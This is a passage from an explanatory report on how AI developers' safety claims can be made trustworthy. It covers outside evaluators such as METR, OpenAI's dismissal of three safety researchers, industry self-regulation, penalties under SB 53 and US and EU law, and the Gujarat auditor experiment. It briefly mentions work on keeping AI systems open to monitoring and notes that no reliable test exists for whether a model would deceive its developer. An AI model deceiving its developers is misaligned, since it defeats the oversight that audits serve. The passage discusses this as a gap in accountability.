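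Money is less of a concern here than in ordinary auditing. METR is funded by donations, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of Anthropic's models. But METR depends on companies for access, and a company that dislikes its conclusions could decline to invite it back. Several developers took part in an earlier METR pilot, and none had the right to approve the final publication, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

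### Three dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator inside a company also depends on what employees feel free to tell it. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said the company told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face.

The researchers deny mishandling sensitive information. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety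 Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their concern that former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three dismissed employees "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what they shared. A company can have a good reason to withhold those details, since explaining a leak may repeat it. It also needs some limits on what employees tell outsiders, or it could never safely give an evaluator access.

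Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages or the policies. The dispute could weaken outside evaluation at OpenAI whoever is right. If employees can't tell which conversations with METR might get them fired, they will tell it less, and a report from METR that finds no problems will be weaker evidence. OpenAI could reduce that problem by publishing its rules for talking to evaluators, without revealing anything about the three cases.

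### Can an industry body vouch for its members?

Careful firms sometimes try to repair their shared reputation together, but this can go wrong, as it did with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members, allowing for plant size and products. Members did not cut pollution faster than non-members, and may have cut it more slowly. The programme had no outside checks and no penalties, since the trade association did not expel members that fell short of its codes.

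Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013), however, estimated that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. In a separate study, they found that members' pollution, weighted by toxicity, rose compared with that of similar plants. The programme may have reduced explosions, which worried neighbours most, but done little about emissions they couldn't see.

A programme without penalties can also attract careless firms, which have more to gain from a good name they didn't earn. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) found that the more polluting chemical firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, whereas a forestry programme that could expel its members avoided this problem.

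In the worked example, 34 of the 60 firms remaining after A's exposure were honest and 26 were not. If an industry code attracts 60 percent of the honest firms and 90 percent of the dishonest ones, about 20 honest and 23 dishonest firms join. A member then has a 47 percent chance of being honest, compared with 57 percent for the industry as a whole. A regulator who treated membership as reassuring would therefore relax scrutiny of the firms more likely to be dishonest.

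After the chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme, investors marked down other chemical companies less when one company had an accident. They had some reason to do so if the programme prevented accidents. But a programme that reassures outsiders without making anyone safer removes the pressure to improve, and the next failure will discredit the programme as well as the firm.

The American nuclear industry took a stricter approach. Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, its utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of experienced operators to each plant about every two years and grades it from 1 to 5. INPO officials discuss the grades in front of the other companies' chief executives, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. In 1987, the government shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania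 because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and the top executives soon left.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. INPO was only partly responsible for this, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was also tightening its rules, and plants took INPO's advice seriously in large part because the commission threatened to close them. The system also missed a problem that had been growing for years at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid.

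INPO keeps its grades confidential, so the public can't use them to tell a good plant from a bad one. The confidentiality may make operators more candid. The institute protects careful companies mainly by making a disaster at a careless one less likely.

### How the Frontier Model Forum compares

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 as an industry body for the safety of the most advanced AI models. Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In its first two years, the Forum paid for safety research and published guidance on testing. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

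Sharing that information could make models safer, much as OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records. But the Forum did not set out to inspect its members, grade them or penalise them for breaking promises, so it is more like early Responsible Care than INPO. Membership shows that a company builds advanced models and takes part in safety discussions. An outsider who infers more than that is relying on the members' own word.

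INPO would be hard to copy. American utilities mostly had regional monopolies, so a plant manager lost little by showing a visitor from another utility how things worked. AI developers compete for the same customers, and Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report to keep it from competitors. The Forum could avoid some of that problem by employing its own inspectors rather than borrowing them from its members. The inspectors would still need something like the insurer's premiums or the regulator's threat to enforce their findings.

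### Wording that outsiders can hold a company to

A developer can also make its claims easier to check by wording them carefully. Waymo says its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver", according to Axios. Waymo's own figures support that for crashes causing serious injury, which are about 19 times rarer. But crashes causing any injury are between five and six times rarer, and police-reportable crashes are about three times rarer by the IIHS' count. Waymo could instead claim "95 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same city streets", which is less catchy but would not leave it open to a charge of overclaiming.

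Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments using facts such as unemployment figures. Giving a numerical range around an estimate lowered trust only slightly, while vague verbal warnings that the number might be wrong lowered it more. METR followed the better practice of giving numbers when it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, as Bot Mutiny reported.

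Reporting failed tests matters as much as reporting successful ones. A developer that runs 20 tests, fails 4 and publishes only the other 16 can report a perfect score without making a false statement. If it publishes the list of tests before running them, readers will notice that four are missing. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour in advance and had to report that one was far too low, which makes their other results more believable.

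Corrections should reach the people who saw the original claim. When Kevin Weil of OpenAI deleted his post about the ten Erdős problems, anyone who had already read it could have gone on believing it. An equally prominent correction in the same place would have reached more of them. In May, METR (2026) revised its review of an Anthropic risk report more openly, publishing the original and new versions together and explaining the differences in an appendix.

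A developer's promise to correct its errors prominently can be evidence that it is careful, if it makes the promise in advance and outsiders can find the errors. Suppose the embarrassment of each public correction harms a developer by 5 units, and the extra trust from the promise benefits it by 1 unit per claim. A careful developer that gets 1 claim in 20 wrong expects to lose 0.25 units per claim from corrections, while a careless one that gets half its claims wrong expects to lose 2.5. Only the careful developer gains overall by making the promise and keeping it.

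## Which penalties and outside checks limit the damage?

A developer that promises to correct its own errors chooses its own penalty. Governments can impose a larger one on companies that overclaim. External audits help outsiders tell honest companies from dishonest ones.

Effective penalties can also protect bystanders. In the worked example with the regulator, 90 percent of claims were honest in a strict industry and 50 percent in a lax one, and exposing firm A lowered belief in firm B by 13 points. Suppose penalties raise those rates to 95 and 80 percent. The share of false claims then falls from 30 to 12.5 percent. If the regulator knows the penalties are working, each exposure also does less harm, lowering belief in B by only 4.5 points (from 87.5 to 83 percent), because even a lax industry is now mostly honest.

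### What the law forbids

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of the most computing-intensive AI models. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. It also bars developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misleading people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

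The law exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless claim is not exempt. As worded, the ban covers exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance.

But "catastrophic risk" means a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A false hallucination rate for hospital software would normally fall outside that definition, as would most of the claims about teenagers' safety in the state suits against OpenAI. Consumer-protection law covers such claims if they mislead customers, and securities law does if they mislead investors.

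| Law | What the government must prove | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The statement was materially false or misleading, and the good-faith exemption does not apply | $1 million per violation |
| Federal consumer-protection law (FTC) | The claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision | Usually no fine for a first offence, then just over $50,000 for each violation of an FTC order |
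| Federal securities law (SEC) | The statement misled investors about something important; some charges require only carelessness, but the main fraud rule requires knowledge or recklessness | For the worst violations, about $1.2 million each for a company or the amount it gained, whichever is larger, plus repayment of profits |

The FTC does not have to prove that a company meant to deceive. This makes it easier for the FTC to act against selective disclosure and ambiguous names, where intent is hard to prove.

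### Who has paid so far?

Since 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, has brought several cases over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has brought similar cases on behalf of customers.

| Company | Claim that the agency challenged | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia (SEC, 2024) | It used clients' data in its AI investment predictions | $225,000 |
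| Global Predictions (SEC, 2024) | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | $175,000 |
| DoNotPay (FTC, 2024) | Its "robot lawyer" could do a human lawyer's work | $193,000 |
| Evolv (FTC, 2024) | Its AI scanners would detect weapons and ignore harmless items | None, but some schools could cancel their contracts |
| Presto Automation (SEC, 2025) | Its AI took drive-through orders without human help | None |

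Only the Evolv case clearly concerned safety. The others were about capability or whether a company used AI at all. They show that American agencies will punish overclaims about AI, but provide little evidence of how those agencies would treat a leading developer's claim that its model is safe.

Prosecutors have gone further and charged individuals with crimes. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors the app used AI to complete purchases, when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were doing it by hand. Each of the two charges carries up to 20 years in prison.

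California does not appear to have fined anyone under SB 53 yet. The law covers cases like the Midas Project's disputed accusation that OpenAI broke its own framework.

### Are the fines large enough?

Let *G* be the gain from a false claim, *p* the chance of punishment and *F* the fine. A company that cares only about money will overclaim if

*G* > *p* × *F*.

If the chance of punishment is 20 percent, a fine of $1 million deters only false claims worth less than $200,000. SB 53's penalties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Even the smallest of them would expect to profit from a false claim that raised its annual revenue by more than 0.04 percent at no extra cost.

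An earlier version of the bill set the maximum penalty at $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. At the same chance of punishment, that would have deterred false claims worth up to $2 million, still a small sum for such companies. But California could treat repeated statements as separate violations, and a company caught lying would also lose customers and pay lawyers. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes that the attorney general enforces the law and that penalties depend on the severity of the violation.

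European law allows much larger fines. The EU can fine a provider of general-purpose AI up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for violations that include giving officials misleading information they requested. For a developer with revenue of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. A 20 percent chance of that fine would deter false claims worth up to €60 million to the developer.

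Officials can also threaten to take away something a company needs. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing to avoid a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence. A threat like this works without anyone having to calculate how much the company gained from the name.

None of these fines compensates bystanders, because the money goes to the government. American companies can sue a competitor for false advertising under the Lanham Act, a federal law, but they must show that the advertising damaged their own sales or reputation. A careful developer could show this fairly easily if customers chose its rival because of a false claim. It would be harder if customers gave up on AI products after the claim was exposed, since the developer would have to separate that loss from everything else affecting its sales.

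### Do penalties teach companies to say less?

Penalties for false statements may encourage silence, because a company can't be punished for a statement it never makes. Commenters on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, debated this. One thought the penalty would do more good than harm if developers had to publish enough detail about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 probably requires. Another replied that companies already had reasons to avoid the subject.

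SB 53 limits how much large developers can withhold. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But a summary can be accurate and still too vague to be useful.

Vague claims are also safer under securities law. American courts often dismiss cases over statements such as "we take safety seriously" because no reasonable investor would rely on them. A company that gives a precise failure rate takes a greater legal risk than one that calls its model "industry-leading", although the precise claim is more useful to a regulator.

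Penalizing companies for breaking their own safety frameworks creates a similar problem, because weaker promises are easier to keep. Zhu found that three-quarters of material changes to safety frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. This is consistent with that concern but does not show that the law caused the changes, since companies also had competitive reasons to relax their promises.

Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to be vague by specifying what developers must report, such as how many tests they ran, how many failed and how they defined failure. Developers could then be punished for reporting a false number, and it would be obvious if they left one out.

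### What happened when factories stopped choosing their auditors

The best experimental evidence on auditors' honesty comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required many factories to have a yearly environmental audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 factories, mostly textile plants. They randomly assigned about half to a new system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

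To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. The old system was badly corrupted. Auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for particulates (fine solids in smoke), but the engineers found 59 percent above it. Across all pollutants, auditors gave false passes to 29 percent of readings.

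The auditors had often not taken all the measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. An auditor who intended to report a pass anyway could save money by skipping measurements.

Gujarat already had rules for auditors that looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to renew their certification every two years and could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. They could lose their certification for a false report. These rules did not change who chose and paid the auditor.

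The new system had four parts, each of which dealt with a different problem.

| Change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|
| The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random | Factories could shop for a lenient auditor, and auditors could win business by being lenient |
| A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit | Auditors' pay depended on pleasing the factory, and competition had pushed prices below the cost of doing the work |
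| Engineers rechecked a random 20 percent of readings without warning | Auditors could invent readings or take bribes without anyone noticing |
| In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more | With a flat fee, careful work paid no better than careless work |

The parts also supported one another. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring. Higher pay alone would not stop an auditor from also taking a bribe. Rechecks would be less effective if factories could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still help auditors win business.

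False passes fell by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories under the new system. At least part of the improvement therefore came from changing auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

Reported passes also became more reliable. If auditors never failed a reading that should have passed, about 66 percent of reported passes were correct under the old system and about 92 percent under the new one. Before the experiment, officials barely reviewed the audits because they considered them so unreliable, so a clean factory gained little from an honest report.

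The factories then cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the smaller fall in air pollution could be due to chance. Limiting the influence of a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group reduces the 0.21 estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The cuts seem to have come mainly from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

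This pattern fits how officials punished factories. They reserved the harshest penalties for factories far above the limits, and in the year before the experiment they had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories. Honest audits helped officials target those penalties more accurately. Without the penalties, a factory would have had less reason to care what its auditor reported.

The experiment introduced the first three changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is some separate evidence for the effect of the accuracy bonus. Reported pollution under the new system had been falling but jumped when the bonus began, though other differences between the two years could have contributed.

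### Who will choose AI's auditors?

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, agreeing to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight: controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

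The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the commitments remain voluntary and that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. On January 1, outsiders will therefore be able to check whether a company has hired an auditor, which a careless company can do as easily as a careful one, but perhaps not whether the auditor has found anything.

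The accord lets the company choose its auditor, as Gujarat's old system did. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls being checked, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the gaps are visible in the accord's terms.

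Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), also by someone in the business, argues that auditors who work properly need protection from competitors who undercut them. Gujarat's prices show what can happen without that protection. Desai's proposals include minimum qualifications, published methods and disclosure of conflicts, but the proposals would not be enough on their own. Gujarat also had qualifications and certification, but its auditors still gave false passes.

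Anthropic has been unusually open about the problem of a developer paying its own evaluator. It chose the consulting firm Accenture as one of its evaluators and is paying for the work, but it said pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the technology.

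An AI version of the Gujarat system would have an independent body assign auditors at random and pay them from a fund that all developers paid into. Other evaluators would repeat a random sample of each auditor's tests. This would be harder than in Gujarat. There are few leading developers and few qualified evaluators, so random assignment would leave little choice. Developers would also worry about an auditor taking their secrets to a competitor.

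Bonuses for accuracy would also be riskier for AI evaluators than for engineers measuring a chimney. Two engineers should get similar readings from the same chimney, but two AI evaluators may agree because they both missed the same danger, and paying them to agree would then reward that mistake.

### What Congress and Europe might add

Some bills before Congress would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators, and so from picking lenient ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would forbid developers to release advanced AI systems unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Developers could still lobby the government for lenient tests.

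Under the 2023 version of Thune and Klobuchar's bill on AI standards, companies would have certified their own compliance with testing standards for the riskiest systems. That could make a false certificate easier to punish, but a certificate would not give a regulator independent evidence unless somebody checked it. Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

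California also considered compulsory audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required them from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to the California State Assembly. The final law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators. A regulator can therefore learn that a company had little outside checking, but the law does not require the company to get more.

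Signatories to the EU's code of practice are expected to use independent outside evaluators for models that could cause large-scale harm. They are exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. Companies choose their own evaluators. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign in 2025.

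Unlike the accord, the code requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, including its safety evidence, and lets officials ask for more. Officials can then compare a developer's public claims with what it told the office, much as FDA reviewers can compare a journal article with the original trial data.

### How much should auditors see?

In their 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Brundage and colleagues call for deep and secure access to information that developers do not publish. They suggest four levels of assurance, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checks meant to catch a developer trying to deceive the auditor. If auditors used these levels, readers could tell a brief inspection from a thorough one, even if both ended in a pass.

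Anthropic proposes placing evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and speak directly to staff. That would let them check claims about internal systems, which regulators often can't see. METR already has such access to Anthropic, but only because the company agreed to it.

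An evaluator with this much access may also become close to the people it is meant to judge. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company, which removes one conflict of interest but doesn't prevent an evaluator from softening a report to be invited back. Under the Gujarat system, the factory had no say in whether an auditor returned.

### When an audit fails

A bad audit can itself cause one developer's false claim to reduce trust in another's. Suppose the regulator knows that 70 percent of the industry's claims are honest, so a false claim by developer A would not, on its own, change its view of developer B. Both developers passed an audit by the same auditor, who passes 95 percent of honest claims. The regulator thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the auditor is careful and passes 10 percent of false claims, and a 10 percent chance that the auditor is careless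 and passes 90 percent of them. Given both passes, the regulator should put the probability that B's claim is honest at about 92 percent.

When A's claim turns out to be false, the chance that the auditor is careless rises from 10 percent to about 50 percent, and belief in B falls 10 points to 82 percent. Belief in B falls only because B shared an auditor with A. If the two had used different auditors with unrelated standards, it would not have changed.

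Distrust of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen may have lowered the share prices of companies it audited. In January 2002 the firm admitted destroying documents from its audit of Enron, an energy company that had collapsed after an accounting fraud. Paul Chaney and Kirk Philipich, in *Shredded Reputation* (2002), found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell over the following days. Karen Nelson, Richard Price and Brian Rountree (2008) later argued that other news affecting the same companies could explain the fall, so it is uncertain how much came from distrust of Andersen.

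Independent rechecks could limit this damage by showing which of an auditor's other passing results were sound. They could also catch a careless auditor before a scandal occurs. Using several auditors would help too, but not if they all relied on the same faulty test.

### What an auditor can't check or publish

Auditors in Gujarat knew what to measure, in which units and against which legal limit, but AI evaluators often have no equivalent standard. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even an independent auditor can't establish whether a model would deceive its developer if no reliable test for that exists.

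Auditors can more easily check claims about what a company did, such as whether it ran the tests it described, reported the failures and kept its safeguards switched on. An auditor comparing Anthropic's records with its stated policy might have found the gap in its biological-weapons filters. But a company can follow all its procedures and still have a dangerous model, so it should not advertise the model as safe because it passed an audit of those procedures.

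Audits also go out of date, and sooner for AI models than for factory chimneys, because a developer may retrain a model or change its safeguards within weeks. Desai describes a new certification for AI agents that includes retesting every quarter. Quarterly tests are better than a yearly check, but a company could still release a substantially different system between them. If each report named the exact version tested and the date of each test, readers could at least see what it covers.

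Secrecy limits what the public can learn even from a good audit, as happened when Anthropic removed material from METR's November report. A government check can be just as hard to assess from outside. In September 2026, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump to publish the confidential framework that federal officials were using to review advanced models. People who don't know what a review covers can't tell what a company has proved by passing it.

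SB 53 offers a partial solution. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from its published reports, but it must keep the full version for five years and, as far as it safely can, describe what kind of information it removed and why. An investigator could then compare the two versions to see whether the developer had used secrecy to hide a false claim.
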